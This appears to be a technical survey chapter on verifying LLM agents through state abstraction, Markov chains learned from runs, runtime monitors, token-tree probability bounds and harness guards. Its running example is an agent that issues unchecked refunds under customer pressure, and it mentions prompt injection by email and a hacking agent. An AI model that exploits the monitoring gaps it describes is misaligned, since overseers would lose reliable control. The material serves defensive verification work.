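An abstraction is a function h that assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state h(s). *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a paper on investigating automated systems' decisions, also requires every abstract state to contain at least one detailed state. The nine-state refund table came from such a function. Its state "the check has timed out" includes every order, amount and wording.

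Engineers often define h by choosing n predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the state. States with the same answers go into the same group, so there are at most 2ⁿ groups. For example, the two questions "Has a policy check succeeded?" and "Has the agent paid?" give at most four groups.

The abstract model also needs transitions. The usual rule is that group z can move to group z′ if at least one detailed state in z can move to at least one in z′.

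### When does a grouping lose nothing?

A grouping is exact if the states in each group agree on the facts that the property mentions and have the same probability of moving to each group. In symbols, whenever h(s) = h(s′), we need L(s) = L(s′) and, for every group z,

Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums are over all states t with h(t) = z.

Here L(s) is the set of basic facts that hold in s, and P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t in one step. A grouping that meets both requirements is a probabilistic bisimulation. The requirement on probabilities is also called lumpability, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) credits to Kemeny and Snell (1960). Two grouped states may lead to different detailed states as long as they have the same total probability of moving to each group. For example, one conversation can continue with "Sorry for the delay" and the other with "Apologies,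 this is taking a while" if both count as waiting. When the grouping is exact, the abstract states form a Markov chain, and the probability of an unchecked refund is the same in that chain as in the full tree. If the checker only has to determine what is possible, grouped states need only agree on the basic facts and be able to move to the same groups.

Suppose that some customers insist ten times in one conversation. The agent never gives in to half of them, and gives in to the other half 40% of the time at each demand. A tester who merges the two halves would use the average, 20%, and calculate that the agent gives in within ten demands with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The true figure is about 50%. The merged state omits which half a customer belongs to, but the history contains evidence about it. If the agent has held out five times, there is about a 93% chance that it will never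 give in to this customer. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that an abstraction must be Markov for the probabilities of the hidden details to depend only on the current abstract state. Abstractions learned from data usually aren't guaranteed to be Markov.

*The Critical Horizon* points out that an engineer can always make a grouping exact by adding more abstract states. Here, two states for insistent customers would be enough. In the extreme case, every detailed state is its own group, and this reproduces the full tree.

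A language model will rarely meet the requirement exactly, because two different prompts nearly always give slightly different probabilities, but small errors are tolerable for some purposes. Suppose the merged state's probability of moving next to any set of groups is within ε of the probability from each detailed state it contains. The error in the probability of any event within k steps is then at most kε. For runs of 20 steps and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be below 5 in a million just to make this limit smaller than the failure rate.

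### Too many runs or too few

An inexact grouping can still support a proof. When transitions between groups are defined in the usual way, the abstract model is an over-approximation, which means it includes a counterpart of every real run but may also include runs that could never happen. If no abstract run breaks the rule being checked, no real run does either, but a violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm.

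An under-approximation, such as a collection of recorded runs, contains only things the real system can do, but not all of them. Any violation in it is real, but finding none doesn't prove that other runs are free of violations.

A model can over-approximate an agent's recorded runs without over-approximating the agent itself. Cho and colleagues start with a prefix tree, which contains only recorded sequences, and then merge all states that have the same last action. The merged model can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, and they call it an over-approximation. But it still lacks any step that never appeared in the recordings. They also delete most transitions that occur only once, to remove one-off digressions. If a single recorded run went straight from a timeout to a refund, this could delete a transition that a safety check needs.

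### Two merges in the refund example

Suppose a customer has two orders, 1001 and 1002, and the harness allows a refund only after a policy check has approved that same order. To reduce the number of states, an engineer merges all histories in which a policy check has succeeded. The merged state no longer records which order the agent checked, and it allows a refund of either order because each refund is possible after some of the merged histories. The checker therefore reports a violation in which the agent gets approval for order 1001 and then refunds order 1002. This is a false alarm because the real harness would block that refund.

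The same merge can cause the opposite mistake if the engineer also simplifies the rule to "no refund before a successful check". The checker would then find no violation even in a harness that never compares order numbers and so could let the agent refund the wrong order.

Suppose the engineer merges all conversations in which the check has timed out and the customer insists, whether or not the customer also claims that a manager approved the refund. The merge is harmless if the harness blocks unapproved refunds, because a customer's claim is not an approval. In the original example, the harness blocks nothing and the agent can pay in either case, so the merge doesn't affect a model without probabilities.

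The claim does affect the failure rate. Say the agent gives in 18% of the time without the claim and 58% of the time with it, and 5% of insistent customers make the claim. The average is still 20%. If the trick spread to half of them, the average would rise to 38%, and unchecked refunds would rise from 1 to 1.9 in 10,000 conversations. The shop could not predict this increase from the model, because the merged state contains only the old average.

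### Counterexample-guided refinement

Engineers don't have to guess in advance which details matter. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a coarse grouping and adds detail only where a false alarm shows that it is necessary. For the two orders, it works as follows:

1. The checker searches the coarse model and finds the run in which the agent checks order 1001 and refunds order 1002.
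2. A program replays this run on the detailed model. After the check, only order 1001 has an approval, so the harness blocks the refund and the replay gets stuck. The counterexample is spurious.
3. The program examines the merged state in which the replay got stuck. It contains histories where only order 1001 has an approval, which the replay can reach, and histories where order 1002 has one, from which the refund is possible. The coarse model combined the past of one with the future of the other.
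4. The program splits the merged state with a new predicate, "Has a check approved order 1002?"
5. The checker searches again and finds the mirror-image false alarm, in which the agent checks order 1002 and refunds order 1001. After a second split it finds no violation, which proves the rule for the detailed model.

If the harness required only that some order had an approval, the replay in step 2 would succeed and the program would report a real violation.

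*CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) notes that this loop must end in a finite system, because each refinement makes the grouping finer and there are only finitely many states to separate. The loop is not guaranteed to end for an agent whose context can grow without limit.

This kind of refinement would also never undo the merge that hides the manager's claim. The agent can pay with or without the claim, so no false alarm triggers a split. Probabilistic versions of the method can compare rates, but their counterexamples are more complicated because it may take many runs together to exceed a permitted failure rate. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

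The replay in step 2 needs a way to determine what is possible. The harness's code does this for the harness, but a language model gives almost any reply a positive probability, so the program can rarely rule one out. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs instead and treats a counterexample as spurious if it includes a step that no recorded run supports. But such a step may just be rare. A log of 1,000 refund conversations would probably contain no unchecked refund, so the method would rule out the one counterexample that matters. The researchers say their criterion is meant to guide the refinement and guarantees nothing about unobserved runs. Their prototype doesn't refine yet, but it learns a first grouping from logs. In a test on artificial file-handling runs, it raised many false alarms of one type, apparently because some abstract states covered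 too much.

### Testing a merge on the model

A tester can also check a merge by experiment. For the state "the check has timed out and the customer insists", the tester prepares several histories that lead there, such as one with a polite customer, one with an angry customer, and one in which the agent looked up the order twice. The tester then samples a few hundred replies to each resulting prompt, sorts them by action (pay, wait, repeat the check), and uses a standard statistical test to compare the counts. If one history included the manager's claim, about 116 of 200 replies would be payments, compared with about 36 of 200 without the claim, a difference far too large to be chance.

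*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's internal signals. It replaces the signals at one point in a text with signals from another text that is in either the same abstract state or a different one. If the grouping is good, swaps within a state should change the output less than swaps between states.

A test that finds no difference leaves several possibilities open:

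- The difference may be too small to detect. With 200 replies per history, a tester would notice a difference between 18% and 22% only about one time in six. An 80% chance of noticing it takes about 1,570 replies per history, and differences in very rare actions take many more.
- The tester may not have tried the history that matters. Someone who never thought of the manager's claim would have concluded that the merge was fine.
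- The next action may be equally likely after both histories while a later one is not. For example, the agent might ignore the claim at first but accept it when the customer repeats it.
- Sorting replies into actions is itself a merge. "Pay" could include paying for the wrong order.
- The environment may differ even if the prompts are identical, as it can after a refund call times out.

### Markov chains learned from runs

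Several research groups learn a Markov chain from recorded runs instead of comparing states individually. They assign every recorded step to an abstract state and count the moves between states. They estimate the probability of moving from state z to state z′ by dividing the number of moves from z to z′ by the total number of moves out of z. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely the agent is to reach a bad state.

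Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard* (also known as Pro2Guard), use such a chain to warn of trouble. In their main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates define the abstract states: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. In the recorded runs, 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. The method also adds one to the count of every move that makes sense in the domain, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

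The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each task's chain from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

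The stricter of the two stopping rules had a low unsafe rate mostly because it prevented the agent from doing much, with about 87% or more of runs ending neither unsafe nor complete. Warnings were a better compromise, reducing unsafe runs by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite this result in their survey but note that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

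Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tried the method on a self-driving system with no language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 70%, it warned up to 39 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

Thirty runs are too few for a guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the calculated probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. Even that precision would be useless for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The guarantee also covers only errors from limited data. If the predicates omit something in the history that affects the agent, the calculated risk can be wrong however many runs the tester records. Dependence between runs is another difficulty.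 *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from dependent runs as an open problem.

A learned chain should therefore come with a test of its states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that compares the fitted chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states. It keeps the simpler chain only if the longer memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. It also compares the chain's predictions of when runs succeed with the actual times. If the chain fails either test, the paper advises against using it for claims about reliability. On each of 15 sets of artificial runs with a two-step memory, the simpler chain passed the timing test but failed the memory test. A chain can therefore predict success times well even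 though its states omit part of the history that matters. All of the paper's evidence comes from artificial runs, so it doesn't show whether chains fitted to real agents' runs would pass.

Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty about a coding agent's next action in real runs. It was 2.16 bits without any history, 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 bits given the last two, and 0.79 bits given the last three. Grouping by the last action alone therefore loses information, while adding a third action provides almost no more. These are averages, however, and a rare history can matter a great deal without changing them much. On the other hand, *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), which develops a statistical test for the Markov property, warns that including too many past steps makes the resulting decisions noisy.

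A grouping that loses information can still be useful for prediction. On one set of customer-service tasks, the risk scores that Cho and colleagues derived from their merged states ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. But the merged states would not be useful for checking the refund rule, because once the customer has sent a message, the last step is "user message" whether the policy check approved the refund or timed out.

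The researchers also compared their method with ProbGuard on five datasets, where it ranked runs correctly 82% of the time on average, against 64% for ProbGuard. No predicates existed for these datasets, so the researchers used the last action as ProbGuard's state. This gave both methods nearly the same states, so the researchers' method probably did better because its risk scores included additional data, such as message lengths and error rates. The comparison doesn't show how ProbGuard would do with good predicates.

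Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, merge states according to what happened afterwards, which is closer to the bisimulation requirement. They ran a hacking agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and their results into categories. An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the runs in a tree and merged branches with similar futures. In its standard form, Alergia keeps two branches apart only if the observed frequencies of some next step differ by more than

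√(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the runs reached each branch, and α is the accepted error rate. Suppose a shop's log contains 1,000 ordinary insistent customers and three who claimed a manager's approval. With α at 5%, the agent's behavior towards the two groups would have to differ by more than 83 percentage points for the algorithm to keep them apart. The difference of 40 points in the refund example would disappear in the merge.

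The chains still contained useful information about the hacking tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned them into hints for a much smaller model, which had succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help. It succeeded in 17 with the best of four kinds of hint, but in only 1 with the worst.

### Does irrelevant wording spoil every merge?

All of these groupings discard wording, but paraphrasing experiments by Rabanser and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues showed that wording can change a model's behavior even when it is irrelevant to the task. A critic could conclude that no grouping of conversations by meaning is exact, so calculations on the abstract model never apply exactly to the agent.

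That is a serious problem for failure rates, but it doesn't affect the proof about orders 1001 and 1002, which relies on the harness blocking the refund whatever the model writes. The developer can also control which wording reaches the model. Suppose the harness replaces the conversation with a short form containing the status of the policy check (not yet run, approved, refused or timed out), whether the customer is insisting, and the number of retries from zero to three. This gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible prompts. Two histories with the same entries produce the same prompt, so if the model and its settings don't change, the model's reply has the same probabilities for both. Treating those histories as one state is therefore exact for the model's reply.

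For the whole system to be exact, the form must also include everything that affects the environment. The customer remembers earlier messages even if the model never receives them, and a refund that timed out may have gone through. If a second language model fills in part of the form, for example by classifying whether the customer is insisting, wording can still influence that classification, but it can only change which of the 32 prompts the agent receives.

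The agent also becomes less capable. It can't answer a question about a broken parcel if the form has no field for damage, and a coding agent could do little without the text of the code. A developer may accept this for a narrow task like approving refunds, because a tester can then examine the model's replies to all 32 prompts.

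## Has a language model's own behavior been checked exhaustively?

A tester could give a model each of the refund agent's 32 possible prompts, record the chosen actions, and pass the result to a model checker. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for three small tasks. They covered everything the environment could do, but only one reply per prompt. In another paper from the same year, they followed a model's possible replies to a single prompt token by token. They covered many replies, but the ones they left out may have accounted for most of the probability.

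### One prompt for each state

The researchers describe each task as a Markov decision process and let the language model choose the actions. In each state s, an encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the model f writes a reply, and a parser O reads an action from the reply. The chosen action is therefore

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

Their program starts at the initial state and queries the language model for an action. It adds only the states that action can lead to, queries the model at each of those, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Because every state then has one fixed action, the result is a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm calculates its probability of failure.

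One of the tasks, Frozen Lake, is a 4 × 4 grid of ice with the start in one corner, a frisbee in the opposite corner and four holes in between. The agent moves in the chosen direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The prompt contains these rules, the positions of the agent and the holes, and an instruction to name a direction. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a stock trader must not go bankrupt.

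The researchers tested five small models on a single computer. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each task. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | timed out |
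| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained policy | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

On Frozen Lake, four of the five models did little better than a player who picked every direction at random, who would fall into the water with a probability of 0.986. The trained policy's probability of 0.18 is close to ideal. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, calculated that no policy can reach the frisbee with a probability above 0.822, so a policy that keeps going until it reaches either the frisbee or the water must fall in with a probability of at least 0.178.

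Nearly all the computing time went into generating the models' replies. Llama's 691 states in the stock market took 678 seconds, or about a second each. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. At that speed, 691 states would take about a week, and its stock market run hit the five-hour limit. The paper's table still lists a bankruptcy probability of 0 for that run, which an unfinished search can't support.

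### Zero failures without any progress

Storm correctly reports a zero for Mistral on Frozen Lake, which looks like the best result of all, but the agent avoids the water by staying in the top row and never reaches the frisbee. Its Markov chain has only four states and ten transitions, and the only policy that fits these numbers and avoids the water is to choose "up" every time. The agent starts in the top row, where the border blocks every upward move, so it can only slip left or right.

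Some of the other zeros may be just as uninformative. Gemma 3n and Mistral have identical numbers of states and transitions in the stock market. They may never have bought anything, in which case they couldn't lose their money. The taxi prompt doesn't mention passengers or the actions for picking them up and dropping them off, so a model that follows it can at best avoid running out of fuel.

A better property for Frozen Lake is (¬water) U frisbee, which requires the agent to reach the frisbee without first falling into the water. Mistral's policy satisfies this with probability 0, and the best possible policy with probability 0.822.

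Gross used a property of this kind in the 2026 paper. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the numerical weights of small neural networks, which then made the decisions. One requirement was that a taxi finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In one run, a network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0, because its few mistakes were on the route it took. In another experiment, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but completed two jobs every time, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. A tester who picked states at random and counted the optimal choices would have ranked the first network above the other two. However, Storm checked only the small networks, not the language models that wrote them.

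### One seed and no memory

A starting value, called the seed, determines all the random numbers a model uses to draw its tokens. In the 2025 study, the researchers fixed the seed so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply. This made the check possible, but it also limited the check to one of the many policies the same model could follow.

If the prompt is always the same when a customer insists on a refund after a timeout, a refund agent with a fixed seed gives in every time or never, rather than 20% of the time. The checker would report a failure rate of zero for about four seeds in five, and 1 in 2,000 for the rest. The true rate of 1 in 10,000 is the average over all seeds.

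The method also requires prompts that contain only the current state. If the prompts included the history, the search on Frozen Lake might never end, because an agent slipping on the ice can take infinitely many routes.

Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents that setting the temperature to zero, instead of fixing the seed, doesn't guarantee identical replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines report sending a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They received 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

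The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1 gets 0.1. According to Thinking Machines, the number of other users' requests that the server processes in the same batch affects how the software splits up the sums, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives identical results every time.

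Hardware also affects a model's replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that replies at temperature zero differed across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

Small differences like these can matter for a rare failure. Suppose a checker records that the refund agent refuses an insistent customer, but because of rounding the agent pays in 8 out of 1,000 such cases. The agent would then issue an unchecked refund about once in 250,000 conversations, even though it had been verified.

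The engineers at Thinking Machines also wrote replacement software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb ran their models on their own machine, which avoids the varying load from other users. For the later paper, Gross used a cloud service and repeated each experiment three times because the replies might differ.

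### Branching on tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present a tool called LLMCHECKER that doesn't need a fixed seed, because it works with the model's token probabilities. Given the beginning of a text, it builds a Markov chain as follows:

1. It asks the model for the probability of every possible next token.
2. It takes the tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold α or it has taken k of them.
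3. For each of these tokens, it adds a state containing the text extended by that token.
4. It adds an end state that receives all the remaining probability.
5. It repeats these steps for every extended text until the texts are L tokens longer than the original.

A scoring program then gives each text a number that shows, for example, whether it leans towards male or female terms. Storm calculates the probability of reaching a text with a particular score.

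Discarding tokens is essential because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² possible continuations of five tokens. The researchers justify the cutoff with measurements on 153 prompts. The Gemma models' three most probable tokens had a combined probability of over 90% on average, though Llama 2's probability was more spread out.

In the largest experiment, the text began "The player won because", and the settings were α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5.

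| Model | States | Time to build and check | Male-leaning text | Female-leaning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 3.65% | 0.30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.24% | 0.11% |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BERT | 11 | 2 seconds | 0.00% | 0.00% |

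The state counts and times are for the male-leaning query. The zeros for Gemma-7B and BERT are not evidence for or against bias, because neither model produced usable text from this beginning.

Token probabilities also vary slightly between identical runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured them 50 times and found noticeable variation only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 points at p = 0.001. This error is small compared with the probability that LLMCHECKER discards.

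### How much probability is left unexplored?

With α = 0.8, the search may set aside 20% of the probability at the first token, 20% of the remaining 80% at the second, and so on. Let Rₜ be the total probability of the texts it retains after t tokens. If the cap k never applies, every retained text passes on at least a share α of its probability, so Rₜ₊₁ ≥ αRₜ. Since R₀ = 1, it follows that

R_L ≥ α^L.

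For five tokens, this guarantees that the search retains only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability. It often retains more, because the last token it takes at each step usually pushes the total above 80%. But where the cap applies, it retains less. Mistral's state count implies roughly 12 tokens per step, close to the cap of 15, so the cap probably applied often. If the 15 tokens had a combined probability of only 60% at every step, the search would retain about 8%.

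LLMCHECKER sends the unexplored probability to end states that don't count as having the property. Let q be the probability it reports, p the true probability that the model's text has the property, and U the unexplored probability. Then

q ≤ p ≤ q + U.

The reported probability is therefore a lower bound. If the search retained exactly 80% at each step, the true probability of male-leaning text is between 3.65% and 71% for Mistral and between 0.03% and 67% for Llama. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't show that Mistral's bias is stronger. The female figures are lower bounds too, so the table also doesn't establish that any of these models leans towards men rather than women, which the researchers conclude about four of them. With the same 80% retention, a reported probability of zero would be compatible with a true probability of up to 67%.

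*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about a related search for memorized text. The search gives a lower bound that never exceeds the true probability of extraction, but "a lower bound of 0 is also valid".

A high lower bound, on the other hand, is strong evidence, because further searching cannot lower it. When Gross and colleagues gave Gemma-7B the phrase "Lolita, light of my life," the probability that it would continue with something very close to the novel's text was at least 33%.

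The researchers' result also rose with the number of states, as expected for a lower bound. With two tokens, α = 0.9 and a cap of nine, Gemma-2B's probability of male-leaning text was 0.4%. Raising the cap to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the result to 0.5%.

Results for properties that must hold throughout a text are harder to interpret. Gross and colleagues calculated the probability that a story stays readable for ten tokens, with α = 0.6 and a cap of three. The search could have kept as little as 0.6% of the probability, or less because of the cap, and it counted everything it discarded as unreadable. The result was 1.6% for Gemma-2B and 0.0% for Llama. The researchers attribute the difference to readability, but Llama's result could have been lower just because it spreads its probability over more tokens.

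The paper describes its results as exact, which is true for the truncated tree. A developer could make the deployed model match that tree more closely by setting it to ignore the same unlikely tokens, as many systems already do. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 at each step, so the checker would have to do the same. The check would then cover every text of that length that the deployed model could produce.

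### Starting with the most probable texts

LLMCHECKER expands a text with a probability of 1 in 10,000 as thoroughly as one with a probability of 30%. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead always expands the unfinished text with the highest overall probability. Each expansion takes one forward pass, which calculates the model's next-token probabilities. The paper proves that no other order can expand every unfinished text above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes.

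Their tool also reports lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. The lower bound is the total probability of finished texts that break the rule. The upper bound adds the probability of all unfinished texts, so the gap between the two is the unexplored probability. A user can stop the search at any time, and the bounds will still be correct.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, all with system prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. In the toxicity task, the models continued offensive texts by up to 32 tokens, and the search was limited to 2,500 forward passes per prompt. On average, the probability of a toxic continuation was between 68% and 97% for Gemma-3-12B and between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B. Checking one prompt took about two minutes.

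These bounds show that Gemma usually fails on such prompts. But they could not show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because more than 20% of the probability was unexplored. The researchers counted a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the model's replies were acceptable.

On this task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a comparison method based on sampling, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. But the comparison method had to produce guaranteed bounds, so it could only add up the probabilities of the distinct replies it had drawn. A tester satisfied with 95% confidence could discover from a few dozen ordinary samples that two thirds of a model's replies are toxic.

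### From five tokens to 500

A search that keeps 99% of the probability at each step of a 500-token reply is guaranteed to keep only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the total. To keep 99% of the total, it would have to keep about 99.998% at each step. To rule out failures that occur more than once in 10,000 replies, it could discard only about 1 part in 5 million at each step.

The number of texts is an even bigger obstacle. A model with only one plausible token at 450 of the 500 steps and two at each of the other 50 could still produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different replies. LLMCHECKER built Mistral's tree at about 11 states per second, and at that rate, generating all these replies would take more than three million years.

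Short replies in a fixed format are much easier to check. If the refund agent had to answer each of its 32 prompts with "pay", "wait" or "check", a tester could read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The Markov chain would then include the 20% chance of giving in, instead of only the action that one seed produces. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb suggested this extension in their study of the three tasks, but the software they used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities. Many commercial providers don't give outsiders the full probabilities either, so only the model's developer may be able to run this check unless the model is open-weight. The model would also have to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Otherwise the probability of "pay" is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and the tester would again have to search through replies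 hundreds of tokens long.

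## What can be proved when the model may choose anything?

The trees of replies grow so large because the search is meant to establish what the model is likely to write. A tester can instead assume that the model may request any action at any time. The checker then has to show that the harness never breaks the rule, whatever the model does. The nine-state refund model already treated customers this way, letting them accept a delay or insist without specifying how often they do either. But it assumed that the agent behaves well until a customer insists, and the new formal model drops that assumption.

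A language model can write a huge number of different replies, but the harness turns each one into one of a few actions. The refund agent can call one of its four tools or write a message, and the harness rejects any reply it can't parse. For any one order, the refund rule depends only on whether the harness has an approval on record and whether a refund has gone out. This gives four abstract states, none of which includes the prompt. Merging so many different conversations into four states is safe for a proof because the formal model allows every action after every conversation, but it would invalidate a calculation of failure rates.

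Without a guard, the checker finds a violation in one step, compared with four in the earlier model. The agent starts with no approval and no refund, and it can choose to pay as its first action.

Now suppose the harness has the guard from the earlier examples, which blocks a refund unless the same order has an approval on record. From the starting state, only an approval from the policy service can change the state, and a refund can go out only after that. The search ends after finding three states and never reaches the fourth, a refund without an approval. Since the guard keeps a separate record for each order, the same proof covers any number of orders. It also covers runs of any length and every reply the model could write.

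Letting the model do anything also helps find gaps in a guard. Suppose the shop adds a rule that no order gets two refunds. The checker reports a run in which the agent gets one approval and pays twice. The developer could make the guard cancel the approval when the refund tool reports success. But if the formal model includes timeouts, the checker then finds a run in which the refund goes through but the call times out, so the approval stays valid and the agent pays again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that avoids this by recording each call before the tool runs. A single-use action then can't be repeated, even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. But if the first refund failed, the customer has to wait until someone sorts it out.

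### What the developer gains and loses

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so unlike a sampled failure rate, it still holds when the model, prompt or temperature changes, and even when an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email.

The proof does make assumptions about the rest of the system. Sankar and colleagues assume that every tool call that matters passes through their guard, and that the facts the guard reads, such as who owns an order, are correct. If the refund agent could also run database commands, it could pay without calling the refund tool. The guard's code must also match the formal model, and the low test coverage of popular harnesses suggests that developers shouldn't take this for granted. LeanGuard reduces the risk of a mismatch because its policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs. The proof therefore applies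 directly to the code that decides on each call.

The proof contains no probabilities, so the shop can't use it to predict how often the agent will request a forbidden refund or how often it will help a customer.

Most properties that require something to happen cannot be proved. A model that may choose anything may write messages forever, so "every request eventually gets an answer" fails unless the harness provides the answer, for example by handing the case to an employee after 20 steps.

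The checker will also report runs that hardly ever happen. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to announce a refund before it has gone out. The checker reports that the agent can email the announcement too early, even if the model would do so only once in a billion conversations, and the developer can't tell from the counterexample whether a guard is worth adding. Some rules also can't be enforced by a simple guard. Such a guard can compare order numbers and amounts, but it can't determine whether a customer's photo shows a broken cup.

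### Searching a workflow graph

Some developers fix more of the agent's behavior in advance by arranging its steps in a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a decision or a human approval, and the edges show which steps may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads such graphs from four frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI, so nobody has to write the formal model by hand.

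Agentproof checks a rule about the order of events by turning the rule into an automaton, as a model checker does, and searching pairs (v, q), where v is a node of the graph and q is a state of the automaton. If it reaches a pair in which q marks a violation, it reports the path that led there. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, the search examines at most |V| × |Q| pairs.

The search follows every edge, whatever the model would decide there, so a search that finds no violations proves that no run of the workflow breaks the rule. It can also raise false alarms, because it follows paths that no run could take. If a workflow checks twice whether an amount is over $100, the search includes the path on which the two answers differ. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

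Agentproof also has a simpler check that would suit the refund rule. To test whether every path to a dangerous tool passes through a human approval, it deletes all the human approval nodes and searches the remaining graph. If it can still reach the tool, some path avoids the approval. The refund shop could run the same check by deleting the node that its workflow enters only after a successful policy check.

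The researchers tried Agentproof on 18 small workflows they had written. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten had no human approval step. They also checked 15 rules about the order of events. In one workflow, ten random runs had missed a path that skipped the review of a drafted email, but the search found it. No search needed more than 24 pairs, and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. Because the researchers included defects deliberately, the counts don't show how common such defects are in practice.

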